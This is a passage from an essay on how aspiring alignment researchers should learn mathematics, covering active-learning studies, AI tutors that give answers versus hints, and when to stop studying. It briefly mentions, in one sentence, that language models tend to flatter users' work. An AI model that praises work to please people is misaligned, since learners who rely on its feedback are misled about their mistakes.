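*Learning is Not a Spectator Sport* (Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2015) analysed the records of a free 12-week psychology course that Georgia Tech ran online in 2013. Students could watch short video lectures, read text, and do interactive activities that offered hints and explained mistakes. Of the 27,720 people who registered, only 1,154 took the final exam.

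The researchers picked out the students who were in the top quarter for watching videos, for doing activities, or for both, and looked at how many of them came in the bottom or top quarter on the quizzes and the exam:

| | Quizzes: bottom quarter | Quizzes: top quarter | Exam: bottom quarter | Exam: top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a lot, did few activities | 46% | 5% | 38% | 15% |
| Did many activities, watched little | 13% | 42% | 13% | 16% |
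| Both | 2% | 52% | 0% | 31% |

Doing activities was enough for a good quiz score, but the students most likely to excel in the exam had also watched a lot of the lectures. The professor wrote the exam, and some of its questions may have covered things that only the lectures explained.

Koedinger and colleagues also fitted a causal model to the data. A student who did one standard deviation more activities scored 0.44 standard deviations higher on the quizzes, compared with about 0.065 for the same increase in watching or in reading. In the model, quiz scores affect the exam with a coefficient of 0.65, so extra activities would raise exam scores by 0.44 × 0.65, or 0.29 standard deviations, and extra watching by about 0.04. Students spent less time on the activities than on reading the text, an average of 21.6 hours compared with 25.0.

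These are still correlations. Keen students may do more activities and also score higher for other reasons, and adjusting for scores on a test at the start of the course doesn't remove differences in motivation. The quiz questions also came from the same source as the activities, which probably exaggerates the advantage of doing activities.

Of the three studies, this one had the students most like adults studying alone, since they had signed up by choice and worked online. Its subject, psychology, is further from mathematics, but Koedinger and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of an introductory mechanics course in which online homework was the only component that contributed significantly to improvement on the final exam. Mathematics is closer to mechanics than to psychology, so practice probably matters at least as much there.

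### Why a good lecture feels like learning

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested whether learners notice when practice works better. They studied 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard, randomly dividing each course into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In the first class, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the sample problems, while the other tried the problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. Both methods used the same handouts and solutions.

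After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after trying the problems themselves, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile of those who had heard the lecture. Yet they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Of the 17 students interviewed, 15 said the active classes felt disjointed compared with the lectures. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistake a smooth explanation for learning and their own struggle for a lack of it. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately.

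Students differ in how much they feel they learn from active classes. In the surveys reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. But the medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they learned more from active sessions. They already had a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. An adult with a degree might therefore also judge their own learning better, although someone new to linear algebra is still a novice in that subject.

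A person studying alone has no group to work with and no instructor to help, but can still copy the one thing that differed between the two Harvard classes by pausing the video when a problem appears and trying it before watching the solution. The experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts, because the students took each test at the end of the class.

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, tested how watching a skill affects people's confidence that they can do it. They showed some of 1,003 online participants a video of a man pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes. People who saw the trick once rated their own chance of success at 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people who saw it 20 times in a minute rated it at 3.91. Spending a minute instead of five seconds on written instructions made no significant difference to people's ratings. Later experiments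 compared predictions with performance in tasks such as throwing darts, and found that watching repeatedly didn't improve performance as people expected. In the last experiment, holding the pins after watching someone juggle them made people less overconfident.

This carries over least directly to mathematics. The videos in the tablecloth and dart experiments lasted a few seconds and explained nothing, whereas a lecturer gives reasons that a viewer can reuse. But Kardas and O'Brien found that viewers learned which steps to take without learning what taking them was like, and something similar happens with a proof or a calculation. When Strang projects a vector onto a column space, he has already decided that projection is the right tool, a decision learners have to make for themselves in an exercise. Trying one small problem straight after a video takes five minutes and serves the same purpose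 as holding the pins did in the juggling experiment.

### AI tutors that answer and AI tutors that wait

A learner working alone can now ask a language model for the help that a classmate or teacher would give. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) tested two kinds of AI tutor in high-school mathematics. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised without AI. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints without the answer.

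During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the students without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, so their much better practice results didn't lead to higher exam scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says the lack of a detectable loss suggests, but doesn't establish, that GPT Tutor's restrictions prevented the harm. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, much as people do after a good lecture.

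Gregory Kestin and colleagues had a more encouraging result in a Harvard physics course. In their randomized crossover trial, published in 2025, students learned more in the short term from an AI tutor than from an active class on the same material. The class used the kind of teaching that had outperformed lectures in the study by Deslauriers and colleagues, which Kestin and co-researcher Kelly Miller had also worked on. Miller called the result "shocking, and super exciting" in Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). The tutor worked through the same activities as the class, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in person. According to KQED, it encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer.

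| Tutor | What it gave away | Compared with | Result on the test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | answers, on request | practising without AI | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | hints | practising without AI | no detectable difference |
| Kestin's tutor | answers, after encouraging an attempt | an active class | larger gains |

The most likely explanation for the difference is when students saw the answer. With GPT Base they could get it without attempting the problem, and many used the tool as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch". Kestin's tutor did reveal answers, so a tutor evidently doesn't have to withhold them permanently. But the trials differ in other ways. Kestin's students were older, and their tutor replaced a class and had expert-written notes on every problem, whereas GPT Base only helped with practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also points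 out that trials like these randomize which software people use but don't directly observe how much thinking they do themselves.

Research from 2026 mostly fits this explanation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), paid participants solved fraction problems alone, with a panel of tips, or with ChatGPT, which they could ask for hints, answers or full solutions. ChatGPT wasn't available for some of the problems, and on those, people who had used it persisted less and did worse. Participants worked by themselves at a screen, so the result is more relevant to a self-taught learner than a classroom result would be. But their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and they had less reason to care about learning fractions than someone who has chosen to study linear algebra.

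*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) looked for the same effect outside experiments, in millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that AI could easily do for students with problems that it couldn't do as easily, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. The study is a working paper that hadn't been peer reviewed when FutureEd wrote about it.

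*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools, and found equivalent gains with AI and human tutors. The study excluded people who made little effort, answered very fast or kept switching tabs, so the result describes learners who were trying. Both kinds of tutor started from the student's mistakes on a first test and never saw the questions on the second. Anyone can start the same way, by doing a set of problems alone and then giving the tutor the mistakes.

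### Nanda's advice on using a language model

In September 2025 Nanda recommended using language models at every stage of learning interpretability, and said he expected this part of his advice to go out of date fast. Better models have since overtaken the ones he named, but the procedure would work with any good model. It has three main steps.

After reading a paper or learning a new concept, a learner can write a summary in their own words and ask the AI tutor what is wrong or missing. For linear algebra, Nanda suggests doing this with the SVD, change of basis and rank.

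This leaves the work to the learner and uses the model as a critic. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a preregistered trial with the same division of labour, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, which is a large effect, but for a very different skill. A correct summary also doesn't show that the learner can calculate anything. Someone may write that the SVD consists of a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and still not know how to find the singular values of a two-by-two matrix. It also helps to close the paper before writing, since otherwise it is easy to paraphrase sentences one doesn't understand.

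**You can ask for exercises based on a paper.** Nanda suggests, for example, giving the model "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" and asking for questions that test your intuitions about what happens inside a transformer. The model can also write programming exercises in ARENA's style, with blank functions to fill in and tests to run on them.

This step has the best support because it has the learner practise instead of only reading. Koedinger and colleagues suspect that quick feedback also matters, since an analysis of two other online courses, where some activities lacked it, was less conclusive. Research on whether AI can supply this help is fairly positive. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a study in which hints written by ChatGPT led to about as much learning as hints written by people. Exercises may be harder to write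 than hints, though. A model can produce a question that is too easy or has a wrong answer, and a beginner may not notice. Programming exercises are safer because the learner can run the code, provided they check one or two of the tests by hand.

Models tend to praise the user's work, so Nanda advises telling the model that your answer came from someone else and seems wrong, so that flattering you means criticizing the answer.

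None of the trials above tested this trick, so it rests on Nanda's experience. A prompt that implies an answer is bad may also lead the model to find fault with a good one, and a beginner could come away doubting something true. The learner can guard against this by asking for a counterexample and checking it. Suppose a learner claims that a matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 1 can never more than double the length of a vector. A useful critic would offer the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4), which has those eigenvalues but turns (0, 1) into (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The learner can verify this in seconds, whereas a reply that the claim "lacks nuance" would teach them nothing about the mathematics.

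Nanda also suggests giving one model's answer to another, and says that a point both make independently is probably not invented. This check is reasonable for facts about a paper but weaker for subtle mathematical mistakes, which different models may share because they learn from much of the same text.

His list mentions having the model teach by asking questions, but it doesn't tell learners to forbid early answers, as the trials suggest they should. An instruction such as "give me one hint at a time, and show the solution only after I have sent an attempt" makes an ordinary chatbot behave more like Kestin's tutor. But a person working alone can cancel that instruction with one message, whereas the students using GPT Tutor couldn't change its instructions. In a survey of science and engineering students cited in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, 54%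 used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. For someone who keeps asking for answers early, it is simpler to close the chat window until the attempt is on paper.

### Attempt, check, return

All this suggests a simple way to study, whether the exercise comes from Strang, a textbook or a language model.

The learner first tries the problem on paper for 10 to 15 minutes, without the solution or an AI tutor. If they get stuck, they write down exactly where, read the solution only as far as the next step, and carry on alone. The attempt is useful even if it fails. The students in the active physics classes started with problems they didn't know how to solve, and still learned more. *DIY productive failure* tested a stronger version in a large biology course, where students worked on problems before any instruction. It reports better performance than with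 an already well-developed form of active learning, but found very few other studies that made this comparison.

Next, the learner checks the result by computer before looking at the solution. For a derivative, this means changing the input slightly and seeing how much the output changes. The University of Edinburgh's *Maths background for MLPR*, which lists what students need for its machine learning course, has a good example. Let f = xy², with x = cos θ and y = sin θ. The chain rule gives

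df/dθ = y² × (−sin θ) + 2xy × cos θ,

which is about −0.105 at θ = 1. Raising θ to 1.001 in a program changes f by about −0.000106, and dividing by 0.001 gives −0.106, which is close enough. A learner who forgot the minus sign in the derivative of cosine would have got 1.09 and would know at once that something was wrong. Random vectors can check an identity in linear algebra in the same way, and a simulation can check a probability. Such a check can reveal a mistake without giving away how to fix it, so the learner still has to find it.

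A week later, they do the problem again with different numbers and no notes. They wait because a person who has just read a solution can often repeat it from short-term memory. The exact interval is a guess, since neither the physics tests nor the short-term gains in Kestin's trial show what students remember after a week. If the second attempt fails, they put the problem back on the list for the following week.

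### Six problems

Edinburgh offers its students a self-assessment test and tells them they don't have to be able to do all of it, but the answers "should make perfect sense". It also expects them to do later exercises without looking at the answers. The problems below follow that model and use the mathematics from the earlier sections. They should take about 45 minutes with a calculator and no AI.

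1. An activation is (3.4, 1.8). It is a sum of two feature directions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), each multiplied by an amount. What are the amounts?
2. Remove from (4, 1, −1) its component along the unit vector (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). What share of the squared length did you remove? What is the rank of the matrix that does this to every vector?
3. A model gives the correct answer the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and its loss is −ln p. Find the derivative of the loss with respect to w. Then take one step of gradient descent from w = 0, with x = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1.
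4. For which learning rates does gradient descent on 2x² + ½y² converge from every starting point? At a rate of 0.4, by what does each step multiply x and y?
5. A monitor flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of all answers are harmful, how likely is a flagged answer to be harmful?
6. A random variable x has mean 2 and variance 9. What is the expectation of (x − 1)²? What is the standard error of the average of 100 independent draws of x?

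Answers:

1. The amounts are 1 and 3. The second entry gives 0.6b = 1.8, so b = 3, and the first gives a + 2.4 = 3.4. The dot products, 3.4 and 3.8, are wrong because the directions overlap.
2. The dot product is 3, so the component is (2, 2, 1) and the remainder is (2, −1, −2). The squared lengths are 9 and 18, so you removed half. The rank is 2, because the matrix turns one direction into zero and leaves the plane perpendicular to it unchanged.
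3. The derivative is −(1 − p)x. At w = 0, p is 0.5 and the derivative is −1, so w rises to 0.1. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598.
4. The curvatures are 4 and 1, so the rate has to be positive and below 2/4 = 0.5. At 0.4, each step multiplies x by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and y by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
5. The probability is about 27%. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are harmful and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones, and 18/67 is 0.27.
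6. The expectation is 10. Since x − 1 has mean 1 and variance 9, the expectation of its square is 9 + 1². The standard error is √(9/100) = 0.3.

Someone who gets five or six right can probably start an interpretability or evaluation tutorial without studying more mathematics first. That cut-off is a judgement, since nobody has tested these problems on learners. The mistakes are more informative than the total because they show what to study. Strang's lectures on bases and projections cover problems 1 and 2, chapters 5 and 7 of *Mathematics for Machine Learning* cover 3 and 4, and its sections on probability cover 5 and 6. A person who got an answer wrong but understands the explanation immediately may only be out of practice, which the second attempt a week later will confirm or rule out. If that attempt raises the share of harmful answers in problem 5 to 10%, for example, the result should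 rise to 67%.

The six problems test whether a learner can use the mathematics and, to a lesser extent, derive it. A learner considering theoretical work can add a proof to problem 2 by showing that applying the matrix twice has the same effect as applying it once. For any vector x and unit vector u, the first application gives x − (x·u)u. The dot product of this with u is x·u − (x·u)(u·u), which is zero because u·u = 1, so the second application leaves the vector unchanged.

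## Whether to study more mathematics before starting research

A learner who can solve five of those six problems could start a research project this week or take another mathematics course first. The course is tempting because there is always more that looks relevant. The argument for starting the project has four premises:

1. Most experimental alignment research uses a small part of mathematics.
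2. Nobody can tell in advance which further part a project will need.
3. People can fill gaps in their knowledge when a project exposes them.
4. The months of extra study have better uses.

Nanda makes this argument most clearly, writing about mechanistic interpretability. He allows at most a month for the basics, which also include coding a transformer, learning the main techniques and reading some papers. Besides linear algebra, he recommends some basic probability, information theory, optimization and vector calculus, and says that other mathematics is generally worth learning only for fun. He says learners shouldn't expect to feel ready when the month ends, and advises them to move on to two to four weeks of throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days, and learn the rest as they need it.

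The argument works well for most experiments, although some gaps stay hidden even there. It works badly for theoretical research.

### How much mathematics experiments use

The examples in earlier sections support the claim that experiments use little mathematics, though Nanda may underestimate how much he uses. He was on the UK's International Mathematical Olympiad team, then studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, where he sought out the hardest courses. Someone with that background can change a basis without noticing that it takes skill. But he also knows better than most how little of a mathematics degree his research requires, and ARENA teaches interpretability to people who know much less mathematics.

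A more serious doubt is whether published papers show what mathematics the problems need or only what mathematics researchers happen to know. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth argues that most of the field works on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice tries a hard problem, realizes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for other work. Bob tries an easier one, has results after a few months, and keeps his funding. After some years the field consists mostly of people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter.

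If Wentworth is right, a learner can use the mathematics in published papers to judge what they need to join the field, but not what they would need to solve its hardest problems. He acknowledges that his story doesn't establish that the easy problems are the wrong ones. In a critical review below the essay, a reader replies that much of this is people sensibly choosing problems on which they can make progress. The reviewer adds that Wentworth is wrong about some checkable facts, such as the technical background of people in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. Papers on current experimental work are therefore a reliable guide to what to learn for someone who wants to contribute to that work, but not for someone who thinks the whole field is looking in the wrong place.

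### Guessing what a project will need

Even experts disagree about which further mathematics is useful. When a reader of his *Study Guide* asked about learning theory, Wentworth replied that, as far as he knew, it had never produced a practically useful result. Kosoy, however, has built a research agenda on it.

The mathematics that a field needs can also change quickly. Nanda warns newcomers about fads in interpretability. One fad, which he contributed to, was studying small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic. Some of these networks turned out to add numbers using sines and cosines, so a learner might have studied Fourier analysis to keep up. Nanda no longer recommends working on such networks.

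One could draw the opposite conclusion from all this uncertainty and study a bit of everything. A rough calculation shows when that makes sense. Suppose a topic takes T hours to learn, and a project will need it with probability p. If the learner waits, needing the topic costs D extra hours on top of T, perhaps because they first try something that can't work. Studying now costs T hours, while waiting costs p(T + D) on average. It is therefore better to study now if

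p > T/(T + D).

If a topic takes 40 hours to learn and waiting until it is needed would add 10 hours, it is worth studying now only if the chance of needing it is above 80%. Linear algebra meets this threshold for interpretability, but few other topics do. A four-hour introduction that could save 40 hours of wasted work is worth studying now even if the chance of needing it is only 9%.

Uncertainty therefore favours short introductions to many topics over full courses in a few. Wentworth similarly recommends "breadth over depth", arguing that the first exposure or two to a subject brings the most benefit because afterwards you know what questions it addresses and what to look up. One reader of the guide said that abstract algebra had taught them a few lasting ideas, such as that a symmetry is something that stays the same under certain operations, but that they still didn't care about the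 Sylow theorems, a standard part of the course.

### What Alex Turner remembered

The calculation assumes that learners remember what they study, but Alex Turner's experience suggests that they often don't. In early 2018, as a doctoral student in Oregon, Turner became convinced that somebody had to solve the alignment problem. He remembered little formal mathematics or computer science, so he began working through MIRI's research guide at about one textbook a month and published a review of each. He covered set theory, linear algebra, statistics, logic and two volumes of analysis, and later topology and functional analysis.

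Turner did learn to write proofs and to read equations quickly, though he thinks these gains levelled off within months. He did dozens of exercises, but estimated that he had failed to durably learn 95% of what he read. Four months after reading a third of a book on graph theory, he could barely remember what had been new to him. In early 2020 he failed an interview because he couldn't solve a school calculus problem, although he had revised calculus the previous spring. He did retain real analysis, which he used regularly in his research.

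Forgetting makes early study less worthwhile. If the learner studies the 40-hour topic early but needs another 20 hours to relearn it for a project, early study takes 60 hours in total, compared with 50 for waiting. Waiting would therefore save time even if the learner were certain to need the topic.

Turner's solution was Anki, a flashcard program that shows each card again after a growing interval. He found that it worked, and he started to enjoy textbooks again. When he wrote about it, he had about 900 cards and spent around 30 minutes a day on them. That is about 180 hours a year, more than a university course takes, which is a good reason to be selective about what goes on the cards. A learner who uses linear algebra in a project every week gets much of this review from the project itself.

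### Gaps that cause no error

Nanda tells people they can pause a project for half a day to learn some background. This works if they notice what they are missing as they work on the project. Turner thought they usually would, because people who lack a basic skill keep coming back to the same confusion.

That seems right for someone stuck on a proof. In an experiment, however, the software returns a number whether or not the calculation makes sense. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents two sentences differently, and the sentences' activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1). The cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, so the researcher concludes that the model barely distinguishes the sentences.

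But nearly every activation in this model has a first entry of about 10. Subtracting the average activation, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. The original calculation produced no error message, so a researcher who has never heard of subtracting the mean has no reason to stop and read about it, and may spend weeks building on a false result.

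Taking more courses would be a slow way to prevent this. Many linear algebra courses don't mention the problem, and a learner who met it once might forget it. Running the same calculation on pairs of unrelated sentences is quicker. They would also score about 0.98, so a high score here doesn't show that two sentences are related. More generally, Nanda advises researchers to treat every result as false until they have good evidence for it, and to spend five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be false before testing it.

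He also says that noticing your own subtle confusions is one of the skills that take longest to learn, and recommends finding a mentor. An experienced researcher might ask about the mean as soon as they saw the score of 0.98. A learner without a mentor can post the result and code publicly and ask what is wrong.

Hidden gaps raise D in the calculation above, since waiting can waste weeks of work. This is a good reason to learn the core topics well enough to derive results, because nearly every project uses them, but a weak reason to take a topology course before a first experiment, because topology is very unlikely to be the missing piece.

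### What else the hours could buy

The preparation that people recommend varies enormously in cost. The table compares it with five-day projects of 40 hours each, the longest kind that Nanda suggests for beginners:

| Preparation | Hours | Equivalent in five-day projects |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA's reading and exercises | about 8 | a fifth of one |
| A university course, going by MIT's estimate for Strang's | about 150 | nearly 4 |
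| Nanda's month, if it is full-time | about 170 | about 4 |
| Wentworth's own studies | perhaps 8,000 | 200 |

Wentworth says that most of the material in his guide took him five to six years to learn, including one or two in high school. The 8,000-hour figure comes from assuming about 1,500 hours a year. ARENA's eight hours are for people who already know some of the mathematics, and Nanda's month covers much more than mathematics.

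In the summer of 2023, a student new to the field took an online course on the mathematics of machine learning from the University of Illinois, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The course had about 40 recorded lectures, homework, exams and two short programming projects, and it cost $1,272 for undergraduates. The student reported that afterwards they skimmed a reinforcement learning paper in 40 minutes and recognized its references to PAC learning, which gave them some confidence.

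The student got an A but found the course so hard that they decided they probably weren't suited to theoretical alignment work. In May 2024 they began an experimental curriculum instead. They now think most newcomers would do better to start with programming, basic probability, linear algebra and deep learning, and they wish they had spent more of their time at university on research.

The course helped the student choose a direction, but there are quicker ways to find out whether theory appeals to you. The student suggests reading a half-hour introduction to proof writing. They also worry about people who drop out, like one classmate who had spent years developing language software. Such people may conclude that they can't do any alignment research, even though experiments would require much less of this mathematics.

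Turner came to regret how he had used some of his time. In 2022, at the end of his doctorate, he wrote that he had studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt he had to catch up with researchers he admired. Following a list of prerequisites also gave him a clear next step, and he would have felt adrift without the list. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. Turner wanted to read more papers first, but later called that reason a rationalization. Nobody ever feels ready for that task, so people who wait until they feel ready will never do it.

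But Turner is still proud of the mathematics he learned. He used some of it to prove that optimal agents tend to seek power, and two of his papers won spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The experiments he later supervised, with steering vectors in a network that solves mazes, needed far less mathematics. His account shows that studying can be a way to avoid harder and vaguer work, but it doesn't establish that he should have read fewer books.

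Accounts like these are generally weak evidence. Neither person can know how they would have done with less preparation, and people who study for years and then give up on alignment probably rarely write about it.

One clear advantage of mathematics over practical experience is that it doesn't go out of date. The SVD will be the same in ten years, but a learner benefits only if they still remember it.

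### Where Nanda and Wentworth disagree

Nanda and Wentworth agree on more than it may seem, although Nanda allows a month and Wentworth recommends "studying a lot". Wentworth often advises skipping prerequisites. In the discussion below his guide, he applies this even to introductory courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology, because later courses usually review the useful parts. He calls his list of subjects "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each one helps a little and nobody needs them all. He studied most of them because he needed them for a problem that interested him. He also says his advice to study so much isn't for people who are already struggling with a normal course load.

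They differ because they have different research in mind. Nanda is preparing people for a field with known techniques, such as probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Much of the skill is knowing which one to apply, and people learn that by using the techniques.

Wentworth writes for people working on problems that nobody knows how to approach. He argues that if the field's own tools were enough, these problems wouldn't be so mysterious, so the missing tool probably comes from another field. A researcher can borrow it only if they have met it before. For example, he mentions turning a problem about abstraction into one about eigenvectors. A researcher has to recognize that similarity, and without the right background they wouldn't know to look up eigenvectors. Filling gaps as they appear therefore doesn't work for these problems.

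In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth says researchers need roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc. He has tried to train people without this background and concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study. He doesn't think the degree itself matters, and has only an undergraduate one himself. When readers questioned the comparison, he said he chose physicists mainly because they know many applied mathematics tools. He thinks people could learn most of these on their own if they stay motivated.

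The evidence for this claim is thin. It rests on which people Wentworth has seen make progress on the hard problems, and researchers disagree about what counts as progress. One commenter thought originality and a willingness to stay confused for years matter more for these problems than a physicist's skills, and pointed out that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first idea to special relativity. Another reader returned to the *Study Guide* after four years and realized they had studied what was on it. They had enjoyed the material and found it very useful for modelling the world, but were still waiting to see whether it would help improve anything.

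Nicholas Kross agrees that alignment needs a lot of mathematics but doubts that there is time to learn it. He thinks five years is almost enough to learn one or two subfields deeply enough to make an original contribution, but that dangerous AI might be only a year or two away. He therefore challenged himself and others to learn the mathematics deeply within a year or two. His post is a plan, so it contains no results, and he calls his views strong hunches, weakly held.

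MIRI gave a similar reason when its agent foundations team left in 2024. If time is short, that is a good argument for choosing research one can begin soon, but someone who cannot write a proof would still get nowhere in theoretical research.

A learner can decide which adviser to follow by trying to describe the next step of the research they want to do. If they can name an experiment and a technique for it, such as training a probe on a particular model, Nanda's advice applies. If they can state the problem but can't find a technique that fits, Wentworth's does.

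### When AI can prove theorems

Both men gave this advice before AI became as good at mathematics as it is now. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original set in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set and then solved the only problem no AI had solved.

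In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many of the results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

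People now seem to need to learn less mathematics, because a researcher who needs a gradient, a bound or a proof can often ask an AI system for one. AI may even replace some of the breadth that Wentworth recommends, since a researcher can describe a problem and ask which fields have tools for it. This strengthens the case for waiting to study a topic until it is needed. If asking an AI system cuts D for the 40-hour topic from 10 hours to 2, studying the topic in advance makes sense only when the chance of needing it is above 95%.

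But somebody has to check the answers. Suppose an AI system's answer is that the sum of two rank-64 attention heads has rank 128. A person who can derive results about rank will consider the case where both heads write to the same 64 directions. The sum then has rank at most 64, so the correct answer is "at most 128". Someone who only knows how to compute a rank probably wouldn't think of this case, and testing two random rank-64 matrices would almost always give 128, which would seem to confirm the mistake.

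A formal proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but it can't show that the theorem is the one the researcher meant to prove. Suppose a researcher asks for a proof that a monitor flags every answer with a harm score above 1. If harm scores run from 0 to 1, there are no such answers, so the statement is true of every monitor, including one that never flags anything. Lean would accept the proof. The researcher has to read and understand the formal statement to notice the problem.

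Experts also make mistakes when they state and solve problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

Choosing and formulating problems may also become a larger part of the work. Developers can train models with verifiable rewards on problems like those in FrontierMath, because a program can check the answers. In agent foundations, the hard part is often finding the right definition, and no program can check whether a definition of agency captures what people care about. A mathematician recruiting colleagues into alignment in 2026 similarly wrote that people now contribute mainly through their taste in questions and definitions. Nobody knows how long this will stay true, and mathematicians may favor the conclusion because it flatters them.

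AI's progress changes little about the mathematics that experimenters need to learn, because software already did most of their calculations and their job was to interpret the results.

The value of years of study for theorists has become harder to predict. They may need all of it to judge large numbers of AI-written proofs, or AI systems may learn to pose and judge problems before today's students finish their degrees. The safest skills to practise are probably those that help in both cases: stating a claim exactly, testing it on the smallest possible example, and finding the assumption it depends on. Textbook exercises and small research problems both teach these skills.

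### A rule for when to stop

A learner who wants to do experiments can stop general study of mathematics after solving five of the six problems or after 80 hours, whichever comes first. The 80-hour limit comes from the route for programmers that ends at the using level. Eighty hours would take about half of a full-time month, leaving the rest for coding, techniques and papers. People who study ten hours a week should count hours instead of weeks.

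Someone who still gets three problems wrong after 80 hours of study should start a small project, because it will show which of the three topics the work depends on.

After that, the learner studies a topic when a project calls for it:

- They spend up to half a day on it, then return to the project.
- If half a day isn't enough, or the same topic comes up again in a second project, they work through the relevant lectures or chapter, including the problems.
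- If a result depends on mathematics they can't derive, they test it on a case with a known answer before building on it.

A topic that has come up in two projects is much more likely than most to come up in a third, though two projects are a small sample. For example, a learner might come across the SVD in a paper on attention heads and spend a morning learning what singular values mean. If the next project also uses the SVD, the learner could work through Strang's lectures on symmetric matrices and the SVD, with their problems, in about eight hours.

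The rule must differ for theoretical research, because a beginner can't yet tell which mathematics they lack. They should start with the half-hour introduction to proofs and, if they like it, work through a few chapters of a book such as Axler's. After that, they can spend one day a week on a small research problem, even if it goes badly at first. They can leave a subject once they know how it could help with that problem, even if they haven't read most of the textbook. A good test of whether to spend more of the week on research is to take a short published theorem, such as the simplest one about natural latents, close the paper and prove it. Someone who can do this, and can explain where the proof would fail without each assumption, is ready to try changing the assumptions.
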